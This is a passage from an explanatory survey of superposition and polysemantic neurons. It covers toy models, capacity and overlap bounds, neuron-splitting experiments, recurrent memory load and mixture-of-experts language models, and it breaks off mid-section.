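There are 16 ways to assign yes or no to the four cases. A simple readout can compute 14 of them from a and b alone, and all 16 if it also receives M. M helps only because it is nonlinear. A neuron that computed a + b would add nothing, because the readout can compute that sum itself.

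A test for such a combination is to measure the neuron's response r in all four cases and calculate

r(both) − r(a alone) − r(b alone) + r(neither).

The result is 1 for M and 0 for a plain sum. But a positive result is not enough, because any ReLU can make a neuron's response nonlinear. ReLU(a + b − 0.5), for instance, gives 0.5. A researcher would also have to show that later layers use the combination, which they could do by removing it and checking that the network fails only where its output depends on both conditions. The cat-and-car neuron seems a poor candidate, since a cat or a car alone activates it.

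Mixing also has a cost when later neurons need to recover the parts. Orhan and Ma (2014), in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, illustrate this with two neurons that respond to two stimuli, s₁ and s₂:

r₁ = w s₁ + (1 − w) s₂ + noise and r₂ = (1 − w) s₁ + w s₂ + noise.

When w is 1, each neuron responds to one stimulus. As w falls toward ½, the two neurons' responses become more alike. Recovering s₁ means dividing by 2w − 1, so the noise is amplified more as w falls. If the noise in the two neurons is independent, the variance of the error is 1.9 times as large at w = 0.8 as without mixing, and 13 times as large at w = 0.6. At w = ½ both neurons carry the same signal, and no decoder can separate the stimuli.

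In a fuller model with thousands of neurons, Orhan and Ma found that this kind of averaging could reduce accuracy by several orders of magnitude for some pairs of stimuli. The loss was greatest for similar stimuli, and errors grew with the number of stimuli. In their fitted trends, increasing the number of stimuli from two to six multiplies the variance by about 2.5 or 11, depending on how the weights are chosen.

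Some mixtures don't make the stimuli harder to decode. Orhan and Ma found that when two neurons' noise is uncorrelated, the best arrangement gives them perpendicular weight vectors of equal length, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1). This is the 45-degree rotation again. Weighted averages, which are common in the brain, have only positive weights, so two neurons that both mix the stimuli this way can't have perpendicular weight vectors. These results are compatible with those of Rigotti and colleagues, whose readouts benefit from a new nonlinear combination, while Orhan and Ma's decoder has to recover the original stimuli.

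It is less clear how much nonlinear mixing real brains contain. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* compared neurons in the prefrontal and parietal cortex and found only a limited amount in either region, though more in the prefrontal cortex. Mixed selectivity also doesn't have to arise because it is useful, since fixed random connections can produce it. In *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) found that such connections explained only part of the mixing in prefrontal recordings from monkeys. The researchers could reproduce the observed pattern by rewiring the random network with a rule modelled on learning in the brain.

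### Features that are not single directions

All of these explanations assume that a feature corresponds to a direction, at least before any combination takes place. Black and colleagues question this. In a ReLU network, every neuron is either on or off for a given input. Activations that produce the same pattern of on and off neurons in later layers form a region called a polytope. Within a polytope, the rest of the network computes a weighted sum plus a constant. The sum differs between polytopes, so the same direction may have a different effect in each.

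For example, suppose the activation along some direction is x, and two later neurons compute a cougar score of x and a cheetah score of ReLU(2x − 3). At x = 1 the scores are 1 and 0, so the network outputs "cougar". At x = 4 they are 4 and 5, so it outputs "cheetah", although the direction has not changed. Black and colleagues observed this kind of switch in InceptionV1 when they scaled up the activations for a photograph of a cougar. They proposed groups of neighbouring polytopes as a better unit of meaning than directions.

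Their experiments gave this idea partial support. When they grouped similar activations in InceptionV1 and GPT-2, most groups had a single recognisable meaning. Activations for images of different classes had more polytope boundaries between them than activations for images of the same class, though the difference was small. The network's answer often changed where there were few boundaries, although Black and colleagues had expected it to change mainly where boundaries were dense. Some directions had largely consistent meanings across polytopes, and they accept that the network uses such directions.

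Prieto and colleagues define superposition for a chosen set of features, so the other features don't have to be directions. If 2,305 features each have their own direction in a layer with 2,304 dimensions, at least two of those directions must overlap. If a single decoder can also read all 2,305 features back, the layer holds more features than it has dimensions. The polytope view matters more for single neurons, because a neuron might seem to have two functions when the real feature is a region that no direction describes well.

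### What mixed responses leave open

Some neurons may only seem to have mixed responses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) describes neurons that seem to respond to several concepts because the texts that activate them contain the same word in different senses. For example, a neuron that detects the word "bank" in every sense could seem to respond to both rivers and finance, though its only function may be to detect that word.

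Mixed responses therefore do not by themselves show that a network is short of capacity. The causes can also occur together, as when a layer has too few neurons for its features and chance decides which features share a neuron. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether most of the mixing in real networks is necessary, and even whether the final weights contain enough information to determine this.

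Nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a trained language model comes from each cause. Lecomte and colleagues call for experiments that measure how much performance networks lose as their neurons become less polysemantic. If mixing could be greatly reduced with almost no loss of performance, a shortage of capacity could not explain most of the mixing.

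## When it pays a network to share dimensions between features

A layer with more features than dimensions must make some features share dimensions or leave some out. Sharing causes errors when overlapping features are active together, while leaving a feature out causes an error every time it is active. According to the capacity argument, training leads to sharing when sharing causes less error overall.

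### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case is the earlier example h = f₁ − f₂, in which two independent on-off features, each active with probability p, share a single number. Shi and colleagues compare this with a layer that stores only f₁ and always reads f₂ as 0. The comparison uses squared error, summed over both features and averaged over inputs.

Dropping f₂ causes an error of 1 whenever f₂ is active, so the expected error is p. If the features share a dimension, the ReLU readout misses both when they are active together and is otherwise correct, so the expected error is 2p². At p = 0.05, the expected error is 0.05 for dropping f₂ and 0.005 for sharing. Sharing gives a lower expected error whenever 2p² < p, or p < ½.

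This comparison is a little unfair to the layer that drops a feature, because 0 is not its best guess. Guessing the mean, p, lowers the cost to p(1 − p), and sharing is then cheaper only if p < ⅓. But the ReLU readout isn't the best one for sharing either. When h is 0, the features are either both absent or both present, and a better decoder would output the probability that they are present. With the best decoder on each side, sharing costs

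2p²(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²),

which is less than p(1 − p) for every p between 0 and 1 except ½, where the two are equal. The exact threshold therefore depends on the decoder, but sharing is far cheaper for rare features in all three comparisons.

A linear readout, by contrast, gains nothing from sharing. Let v = p(1 − p) be the variance of each feature. The features are independent, so h has variance 2v, half of it from each feature. The best linear estimate of f₁ explains a fraction of its variance equal to the squared correlation between f₁ and h:

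Cov(f₁, h)² / (Var(f₁) × Var(h)) = v² / (v × 2v) = ½.

The same holds for f₂, and p cancels out. Each feature has an error of v/2, so the total error is v, which is exactly the error from dropping one feature and guessing its mean.

| Arrangement and readout | Cost | Cost at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep f₁, read f₂ as 0 | p | 0.05 |
| Keep f₁, read f₂ as its mean | p(1 − p) | 0.0475 |
| Share, best linear readout | p(1 − p) | 0.0475 |
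| Share, ReLU readout | 2p² | 0.005 |

The best linear estimates are p + h/2 for f₁ and p − h/2 for f₂. When p is 0.05 and only f₁ is active, these are 0.55 and −0.45 instead of 1 and 0, so the linear readout makes a large error even with a single active feature.

### Training on artificial features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training finds such arrangements. They generated artificial data with d features. Each feature is active with probability p, and an active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1. A network compresses the features into an activation h of m numbers, the usual weighted sum of feature directions, and then tries to reconstruct each feature:

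reading of feature i = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ).

The model uses the same direction wᵢ to store feature i and to read it. Training adjusts the directions and biases to minimise the loss, which is the sum of the squared reading errors for all features, each weighted by the feature's importance Iᵢ. The importance represents how much a real network's performance would depend on that feature. Because the researchers chose the features, they could inspect the learned directions without estimating them.

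If the readout has no ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)².

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is the penalty for interference, and without a ReLU it always cancels any gain from representing more features than there are dimensions. A linear network therefore keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, no matter how sparse the data is.

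With the ReLU, an input on which only feature i is active, with value 1, contributes

Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ_{j≠i} Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)².

When only one feature is active, negative overlaps cause no error because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. If three features point 120 degrees apart and one is active with value 1, the values before the ReLU are 1, −½ and −½, and the outputs are 1, 0 and 0, which match the input exactly. As features become rarer, more of the loss comes from inputs with a single active feature, so avoiding this error matters more.

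Positive overlaps are harder to remove. When one of five features spaced evenly around a circle is active, the five readings are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. A bias of −0.31 would remove the two false readings of 0.31 but also reduce the true one to 0.69. The trained networks instead had a slightly negative bias and somewhat longer directions.

### Own dimension, shared dimension or none

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, and made each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network represented only the five most important features, each in its own dimension. As the features became sparser, the network represented more of them, with some sharing dimensions. Sharing started among the less important features and spread to the most important ones only at high sparsity. A network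 with 80 features and 20 dimensions showed essentially the same pattern.

A feature can therefore end up with its own dimension, a shared one, or none. To find out what determines the outcome, the researchers returned to the case of two features in one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The result is a phase diagram, like those that show when water is ice, liquid or steam.

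The on-off example reproduces the shape of this map. If the second feature has importance I, sharing costs (1 + I)p², dropping the second feature costs Ip, and dropping the first costs p. Sharing is the cheapest of the three when

p < I/(1 + I) and p < 1/(1 + I).

When each feature is active with probability p = 0.3, sharing a dimension between two features helps if the second feature's importance relative to the first, I, is between about 0.43 and 2.3. Below that range, the network represents only the first feature in that dimension, and above it, only the second. At p = 0.05, the range widens to between 1/19 and 19. The sparser the features are, the more they can differ in importance and still share a dimension.

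Elhage and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for their own data, with three fixed candidates for the pair of weights: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The best arrangement changes abruptly at boundaries where the losses of two candidates cross. The trained networks also showed mostly sharp boundaries.

The optimal weights are more varied than those three candidates. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath calculated the exact expected loss for two features in one dimension without biases. Some of the optimal weights change smoothly with sparsity, which explains a blurred area in the phase diagram. McGrath also found a "confused feature" regime when both features are important and often active. In this regime, both weights are close to 1/√2, and the network outputs the average of the two features as its estimate of each.

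When both features are always active, the advantage of sharing a dimension depends on the network having no bias. Reconstructing each feature as the average of the two gives a loss of 1/12, while keeping one and reconstructing the other as 0 gives a loss of 1/3. With a bias, the network could reconstruct the dropped feature as its mean, ½, which would also give a loss of 1/12.

### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

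Features that share dimensions often form regular shapes. Suppose a network has two dimensions for five features of differing importance. If the data are dense, the two most important features have perpendicular directions. If each feature is active 20 per cent of the time, the four most important form two pairs of opposite directions, and each pair shares one dimension, as in h = f₁ − f₂. If each is active 10 per cent of the time, all five form a pentagon.

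To measure how much of a dimension each feature receives, Elhage and colleagues calculated

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the sum includes feature i itself. They called this the feature's dimensionality. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call it capacity. If a feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, the sum is just |wᵢ|⁴ and the capacity is 1. For a feature in a triangle of unit directions, it is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. A feature with no direction has capacity 0.

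In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the capacities clustered at a few fractions:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Over a wide range of sparsity, the average number of dimensions per feature stayed close to ½ because most features formed opposite pairs, each pair sharing one dimension. The shapes that features form resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons that repel one another arrange themselves on a sphere. A 30-dimensional layer contains many of these small shapes in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its own shape.

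When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features in a pentagon rarer, the others moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer, the best arrangement became two opposite pairs made up of the other four features, with the rare one dropped. Training often got stuck in the worse arrangement, so they had to train each network several times and keep the best result.

The compressed layer had no nonlinearity, and any rotation of it would work equally well, so the results so far do not concern neurons. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to that layer and trained networks with ten features and five neurons, keeping the best of 1,000 at each sparsity. When p was 0.5 or more, every neuron responded to one feature. When p was between about 0.2 and 0.5, three neurons still responded to one feature each, while the other two shared three features. When p was 0.04 or less, each of the ten features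 activated a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. As the data became sparser, the networks went from having only monosemantic neurons to having a mix of both kinds, and then to having only polysemantic ones.

The added ReLU is somewhat artificial in this network because it only restricts how the layer can store features. If the neurons had biases, training would make them large enough to keep every sum positive, and the ReLU would have no effect. In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues had the neurons compute the absolute value of each feature, and again found that sparser data led to more mixing.

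### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis and colleagues explain the three outcomes by treating capacity as a limited resource. Each feature can have a capacity between 0 and 1, and the capacities in a layer with m dimensions add up to at most m. To see why, let gᵢ be the vector of feature i's inner products with all d features. These d vectors span a space of at most m dimensions. The capacity Cᵢ is the squared cosine of the angle between gᵢ and the i-th coordinate axis, so it can't exceed the squared length of the projection of that axis's unit vector onto the space. Over all the axes, these squared lengths add up to the dimension of the space, which is at most m.

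If a layer divides its capacity optimally among features, moving a little capacity from one feature to another cannot reduce the loss. All features that share dimensions must therefore have the same marginal benefit, λ, which is the reduction in loss per extra unit of capacity. A feature has its own dimension if its marginal benefit is still at least λ at a capacity of 1. The layer does not represent a feature at all if the marginal benefit is at most λ at a capacity of 0.

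Sharing also requires diminishing returns. Suppose a network has one dimension for two identical features, and the first half of a dimension reduces a feature's loss by 8 and the second half by 2. Giving each feature half reduces the total loss by 16, while giving one feature the whole dimension reduces it by only 10. If the first half reduces the loss by 2 and the second half by 8, splitting reduces the total by only 4, so it is better to give one feature the whole dimension and drop the other. With increasing returns, every feature ends up with a capacity of either 0 or 1.

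To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues studied a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, with fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of its inputs, and the network adds up the results. A neuron shared by two features computes

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² = w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂² + 2w₁w₂x₁x₂.

The first two terms are useful. The last is interference, since the target contains no products of different features.

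The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average loss then depends on their distribution only through the kurtosis k, which is the average of x⁴ for such features. Kurtosis is high when a feature is usually near zero but occasionally large. With the best constant added to the output, the average loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

As k rises, representing the squares correctly matters more in comparison with avoiding interference.

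One neuron and two features with v₁ = v₂ = 1 are enough to find the threshold. Keeping one feature and dropping the other costs k − 1. If the neuron represents both equally, the best squared weight is (k − 1)/(k + 1), and the cost is 4(k − 1)/(k + 1). Sharing is cheaper exactly when k + 1 > 4, or k > 3, and 3 is the kurtosis of the normal distribution. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the same threshold holds for any number of features and neurons in this model. At or below it, the best solution is to represent each feature fully or not at all. Above it, features share if their importance v satisfies

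2λ/(k − 1) < v < λ.

If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are spread evenly around zero, its kurtosis k is 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.05, k is 36, and the loss in the two-feature example is 35 without sharing and about 3.8 with it. At this value of p, features share dimensions if their importance is between roughly 0.06λ and λ.

The resulting phase diagram has the same three regions as that of Elhage and colleagues, but in the shared region of the squaring network, a feature's capacity rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the feature becomes more important, while in the earlier network it stays near ½ over a large area. The squaring network also puts all of its sharing features into one large group instead of many small shapes, which makes its neurons harder to interpret. With small groups, a suitable rotation can leave each neuron with only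 a few features, but in one large group every neuron mixes many features under any rotation.

### The least possible overlap

The budget also sets a minimum amount of overlap. Suppose all the directions have length 1, and let oᵢ be the sum of feature i's squared overlaps with the others. Its capacity is then 1/(1 + oᵢ). The d capacities average at most m/d, so the values of 1 + oᵢ average at least d/m. Adding up the overlaps over all the features gives

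Σ_{i≠j} (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ d(d − m)/m.

Interference between unit-length feature vectors can be measured by summing the squared dot products over all ordered pairs of different features. For two features in one dimension, this total is at least 2, and an opposite pair has exactly that. For five features in two dimensions, the minimum is 7.5, which a regular pentagon achieves.

For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, the squared overlaps between unit-length feature directions must sum to at least 9,000, counting each pair in both orders. Spread evenly, this gives an overlap of about 0.095 between any two features. With 10,000 features, the overlap rises only to 0.0995. As more are added, it approaches 1/√m, where m is the number of dimensions, or 0.1 here. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that only special sets of directions, called equiangular tight frames, achieve such even overlaps. Interference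 becomes a problem when many of these small overlaps act at once, and how many do depends on the concurrent load.

Shi and colleagues use these results to bound the error of a linear readout when d features share m dimensions and are independent with the same variance v. If the readout reads each feature along the feature's own direction, the total error is at least v × d(d − m)/m. The best possible linear readout has a minimum error of v(d − m), the same as dropping d − m features and guessing their means. For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, the two minimums are 9,000v and 900v. The one-half limit for two features in one dimension is the smallest case of this result.

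The overlap bound does not limit a nonlinear readout in the same way. Two features that point in opposite directions have the largest possible overlap, yet the ReLU recovers both values exactly whenever only one of the features is active.

### When overlap helps

Real features are often correlated, which the calculations so far leave out. Suppose the two on-off features have a correlation of ρ. With h = f₁ − f₂, the best linear readout explains (1 − ρ)/2 of each feature's variance. If the features point the same way instead, so that h = f₁ + f₂, it explains (1 + ρ)/2. Both arrangements explain half the variance when the features are independent, but at ρ = 0.9 the second explains 95 per cent and the first only 5 per cent.

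The errors change as well. With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.9, both features are active on about 4.5 per cent of inputs instead of 0.25 per cent. An opposite pair with a ReLU readout now gives an error of about 0.09, which is worse than dropping a feature. Storing the sum and reading it linearly gives an error of about 0.005, compared with about 0.009 for storing f₁ alone and estimating f₂ from it.

Elhage and colleagues included some correlated features in their experiments. Features that were always active together took perpendicular directions if there was room, and otherwise lay side by side. When they were active often enough, the network merged them into one direction and could no longer distinguish them. Features that were never active together tended to take opposite directions, where their interference would do no harm.

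Prieto and colleagues argue that such simple pairs miss the richer correlations in real text. In their network trained on the words of Wikipedia passages, the readout had a ReLU, as in the earlier toy model, but interference often improved the readings. The clearest example is the word "Beatles", which the network barely reconstructed when it was the only active input. In ordinary passages, related words such as the band members' surnames raised its score above 0.5, and the other words improved the reading in 81 per cent of passages containing "Beatles". The ReLU and a negative bias still suppressed false readings in passages that contained the related words but not "Beatles".

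A network is more likely to use correlations in this way when it has few dimensions or is trained with weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights. Filtering out interference requires directions of about unit length, so the squared lengths for d features add up to about d. If the network stores only the m strongest patterns of joint variation, the total is just m, so weight decay favours storing those patterns. When Prieto and colleagues compressed 12 features with circular correlations, the directions formed a circle with fewer than 6 dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions the features formed opposite pairs, and with 12 each had its own dimension.

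The text network combined both solutions. In a version with 800 dimensions, a linear readout explained at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout. If such a network's directions have unit length, their total overlap still has a minimum. This overlap need not be harmful, but it becomes so when an input breaks the usual correlations.

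A neat arrangement of features doesn't prove that they share dimensions. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another. The cities' positions in its activation space formed a map of the United States, although the data contained no correlations between cities. The map appeared because the network had learned two features, one for each coordinate.

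### What depends on the loss and the data

The capacity limit and the overlap bound are facts about vectors, so they hold for any network that represents features as directions. The equal-marginal-benefit rule assumes that extra capacity never increases the loss and that every way of dividing the capacity budget can be achieved by some set of directions. It does not depend on squared error or on a particular activation function.

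The kurtosis threshold of 3 is much more specific, because it requires independent features, squared error and a network that squares its inputs. The on-off example with a ReLU has a different threshold, either p = ½ or p = ⅓ depending on the guess for a dropped feature. Scherlis and colleagues also mapped where sharing occurs in their own network and in that of Elhage and colleagues, using three activation functions for each. High sparsity led to sharing in every case, but the size and shape of the shared region varied.

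The regular shapes are the least certain to carry over to language models, since a different loss or correlated data replaces them with large groups, clusters or circles. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometry was partly a peculiarity of their model. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, so the findings about that model are solid. But the model's loss rewards accurate reconstruction of every feature, weighted by a fixed importance, whereas a language model learns to predict the next token and has to reconstruct a feature only as far as that improves its predictions.

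The argument also assumes that the network is short of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that the real limit on large models is computation. If inactive neurons required no computation, a designer could replace a neuron shared by five rare features with five separate neurons, which would remove the interference and add almost no computation. Mixture-of-experts models partly achieve this by running only some blocks of their neurons on each input, and Elhage and colleagues predicted that these models would have less superposition.

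## Experiments that raise or lower the load

If features share neurons because there are too few, then adding neurons should reduce the sharing and adding features should increase it. Comparing trained models of different sizes is a poor test of this, because the models differ in too many other ways. In a better test, the experimenter chooses the task's features and changes one quantity at a time.

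### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Kong and colleagues used the true-or-false task described earlier, in which a network must detect whether at least one of several clauses is true. With eight clauses there are 32 inputs, four for each clause. In half the examples, one randomly chosen clause is true and a few other inputs are on. In the other half, no clause is true, although many of these examples are near misses.

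A single neuron can detect one clause by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3), which is 1 if all four inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Suppose the same neuron also has to detect a second clause, so that it computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₈ − 3).

Two inputs from each of two clauses now add up to 4, and the neuron outputs 1 although neither clause is true. These false positives come from clauses that are partly true, so they can occur without two clauses being true at once. In the eight-clause data, a second clause is true in less than 3 per cent of the positive examples, so the concurrent load is almost always zero or one clause.

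Kong and colleagues split each neuron into two or more sub-neurons and divided its incoming weights among them. In the example, the two sub-neurons would compute ReLU(x₁ + … + x₄ − 3) and ReLU(x₅ + … + x₈ − 3). Two inputs from each clause no longer activate either sub-neuron, and there are still eight incoming weights. The extra sub-neurons need outgoing weights, so the researchers removed the smallest weights in the network to restore the original number of non-zero weights. They then continued training the split network and, for comparison, trained an unsplit network for the same length of time.

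With eight clauses and eight neurons, the unsplit network reached an accuracy of 78.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Splitting each neuron in two raised this to 99.4 per cent when the inputs of each clause stayed together, and to 88.7 per cent when the inputs were divided at random. The unsplit network had clear weight patterns for only four of the eight clauses, while the network split by clause had them for all eight.

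Kong and colleagues then varied the load. With eight clauses, the benefit of splitting shrank as they gave the original network more neurons. With eight neurons, the benefit grew as they added clauses, up to about 16, and then levelled off. They suggest that beyond this point even the split network has too few neurons to separate the clauses. The benefit persisted when clauses and neurons increased together, so it depends on the ratio of clauses to neurons and not just on the size of the network.

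The results fit this account less well when the network first passed its inputs through an extra trainable layer. In that variant, splitting improved accuracy by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points at every number of clauses from 4 to 32, with no clear upward trend. Accuracy rose from 86.8 to 92.7 per cent even with four clauses and eight neurons, enough for each clause to have two neurons to itself, so a shortage of neurons can't fully explain that gain. Accidental sharing and slow training of the unsplit network are possible explanations.

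### Why random splitting helps

Kong and colleagues explain the benefit of random splitting by counting collisions. A collision occurs when a neuron connects to all the inputs of two different clauses, and so could confuse them. In the unsplit network, every neuron connects to every input, so eight neurons and 28 pairs of clauses give 224 collisions.

Suppose each neuron becomes α sub-neurons, and each of these keeps a random fraction 1/α of the inputs. A pair of clauses with k inputs each has 2k inputs in total, and a sub-neuron keeps all of them with probability of about (1/α)²ᵏ. There are α times as many neurons as before, so the number of collisions changes by a factor of about

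α × (1/α)²ᵏ = 1/α²ᵏ⁻¹.

For two-way splits and four-input clauses this is 1/128, which reduces the 224 collisions to fewer than two.

The drawback is that a sub-neuron can detect a clause by itself only if it keeps all four of that clause's inputs. Kong and colleagues show that random splitting probably preserves such a sub-neuron for every one of C clauses if the original network has more than

αᵏ⁻¹ ln(C/ε)

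neurons, where ε is the acceptable risk of missing a clause. For eight clauses and a 5 per cent risk, this comes to about 41 neurons, far more than the eight in the experiment. If each of eight neurons divides its 32 inputs at random into two halves, a given clause has no fully connected sub-neuron about 43 per cent of the time. Three or four of the eight clauses would then depend on sub-neurons that each receive only part of the clause, which probably explains much of the gap between 88.7 and 99.4 per cent.

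The number of collisions alone does not predict accuracy. After a split by clause, each of the 16 sub-neurons connects to four whole clauses, which form six pairs, for a total of 96 collisions. A random split is expected to produce only one or two, yet the split by clause gives much better accuracy. Training can shrink unwanted weights, but it can't restore connections that the split removed.

### Does better accuracy mean less sharing?

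Higher accuracy alone would be weak evidence of less sharing, so Kong and colleagues also measured the sharing. For eight clauses, the total feature capacity rose from 3.9 to 7.0 after splitting by clause and to 6.8 after random splitting. The average cosine similarity between the neurons' weights, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.29 to 0.15 and 0.17, respectively. Across different numbers of neurons, larger changes in these measures came with larger accuracy gains.

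Some of this change comes from the splitting procedure itself. Total capacity can't exceed the number of neurons, so splitting raises its ceiling. Splitting also lowers similarity before any further training. If two identical neurons with equal weights, whose similarity is 1, are each split randomly into halves, a half of one and a half of the other share about a quarter of the original inputs, so their similarity is about ½. Both measures are nearly the same for the two kinds of split, although splitting by clause consistently gave better accuracy.

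In a third, more direct measurement, Kong and colleagues took each test example with a true clause, traced which weights contributed to detecting that clause, and counted the weights that served two or more clauses. Networks split by clause generally had a smaller proportion of these shared weights, though the difference was not large in every configuration. They call this analysis preliminary.

They also tried splitting on image classification, where nobody knows the true features. In one experiment, a network with a single hidden layer sorted images into 100 classes, using descriptions of the images from CLIP, an image model trained by OpenAI. The table gives its accuracy in per cent. In the last column, the inputs were chosen independently for each sub-neuron, so several sub-neurons could receive the same input and some inputs might reach none of them.

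| Neurons before splitting | Unsplit | Random split | Independent random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7 | 50.9 | 51.0 |
| 8 | 57.8 | 65.8 | 64.8 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 72.8 | 71.8 |
| 32 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.0 |
| 128 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 79.1 |

Random splitting helps most when neurons are scarce, as expected from the capacity argument. Splitting by groups of seemingly related inputs did no better than random splitting, probably because the groups did not match the real features.

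Another experiment gives more direct evidence that load matters. With ten neurons, random splitting raised accuracy by 0.8 points when there were 40 classes and by 5.9 points when there were 100. With 25 neurons and 100 classes, the gain was only 0.9 points. The number of classes is a rough substitute for the number of features, but the comparison rules out the idea that splitting helps small networks regardless of load.

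Kong and colleagues conclude from the table's last column that dividing the inputs without overlap matters, since independent choices usually did worse. But where the gains were largest, independent choices produced nearly all of the improvement (7 of the 8 points with eight neurons, and the full gain with four). This does not count against the collision argument, which assumes independent choices. The control tests whether avoiding overlap helps, but leaves open whether fewer collisions caused the gain. More neurons also give the output layer more numbers from which to compute its 100 class scores, so accuracy could rise without any neuron becoming more specialised.

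Some of the largest gains from splitting arose because the unsplit network had failed to learn anything. In an image network trained from raw pixels with four neurons in its classifier, the unsplit version stayed at 1.0 per cent accuracy, the same as guessing, while a split version reached 30.9 per cent. The unsplit network had no useful arrangement of features for the split to improve.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that a shortage of neurons limits accuracy even when the number of weights stays fixed. The evidence that mixed functions within neurons cause the loss of accuracy is strong only for the true-or-false task, where the clauses are known and the repaired weights are visible.

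### Holding features in memory

Load can also rise when a network has to store its features for longer. A recurrent network reads its inputs one step at a time and updates its state, a list of numbers, at each step. In *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands*, Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks to output each input after a delay of τ steps. At each step, the state has to hold the value due for output and the τ values still waiting. As a value gets older, the network moves it from one direction in the state to another, so each feature needs τ + 1 directions.

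With five features and a state of two numbers, the best networks behaved as follows:

| Delay in steps | Directions needed for all five features | Features kept | Directions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 30 | 1 | 6 |

At a delay of zero, the network doesn't need to store anything over time, and the five features form the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found. As the delay grows, the network still uses four to six directions, and it makes room by dropping whole features. Keeping all five for a shorter time wouldn't help, because a value that disappears before it is needed doesn't reduce the loss. This is an extreme case of the increasing returns that lead a network to represent each feature fully or not at all.

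Two dimensions can hold six directions because the output passes through a ReLU, which removes negative readings, as in the earlier toy models. The network can therefore place many waiting values in the half of the plane that points away from the direction it reads. This works when values are rare, and in this experiment each feature was active on only 1 per cent of steps. If one value is still waiting when another is due, the waiting value's negative contribution can cancel the correct output.

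Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of sparsity using one feature, a delay of seven steps and a simpler network that updates its state without a nonlinearity. On dense data, the best networks spread the directions over about 90 degrees. On sparse data, the directions covered about 270 degrees, including the whole safe half-plane. The change between the two arrangements was abrupt.

The counts of five, three, two and one come from the best of 100 networks at each delay, so they show the best result training found rather than the typical one. To measure how common the expected arrangements were, the researchers trained 1,000 networks of each kind with a single feature, at several delays and levels of sparsity. Depending on the setting, between 8.2 and 53.5 per cent had the expected geometry. For networks with a nonlinear update, the kind in the table, the range was 8.2 to 31.4 per cent.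 These percentages cover only how the directions of one feature are arranged, and there is no corresponding figure for how often a network keeps exactly two or three features.

Larger states gave similar results. With ten features, a delay of two steps, and states of 2, 5 and 10 dimensions, networks with larger states kept more features, and again kept each one for the full delay or not at all. This pattern may depend on the fixed delay. In preliminary experiments with random delays, some two-dimensional networks kept several features, and one kind of network formed the pentagon again.

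### Mixture-of-experts language models

No one can set the number of features in a language model, but some designs change how many neurons a model can practically have. A mixture-of-experts model has separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models have less superposition. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction in their survey, but a comparison of neurons in mixture-of-experts and ordinary models comes close.

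In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) applied sparse probes to 12 language models. They chose 58 concepts from four categories: parts of speech, computer code, the typesetting language LaTeX, and ordinary text. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept, and trained probes that used between 1 and 64 neurons. They scored each probe by F1, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with misses and false alarms. If a probe using one neuron scores nearly as well as one using 64, the model has concentrated the concept in that neuron.

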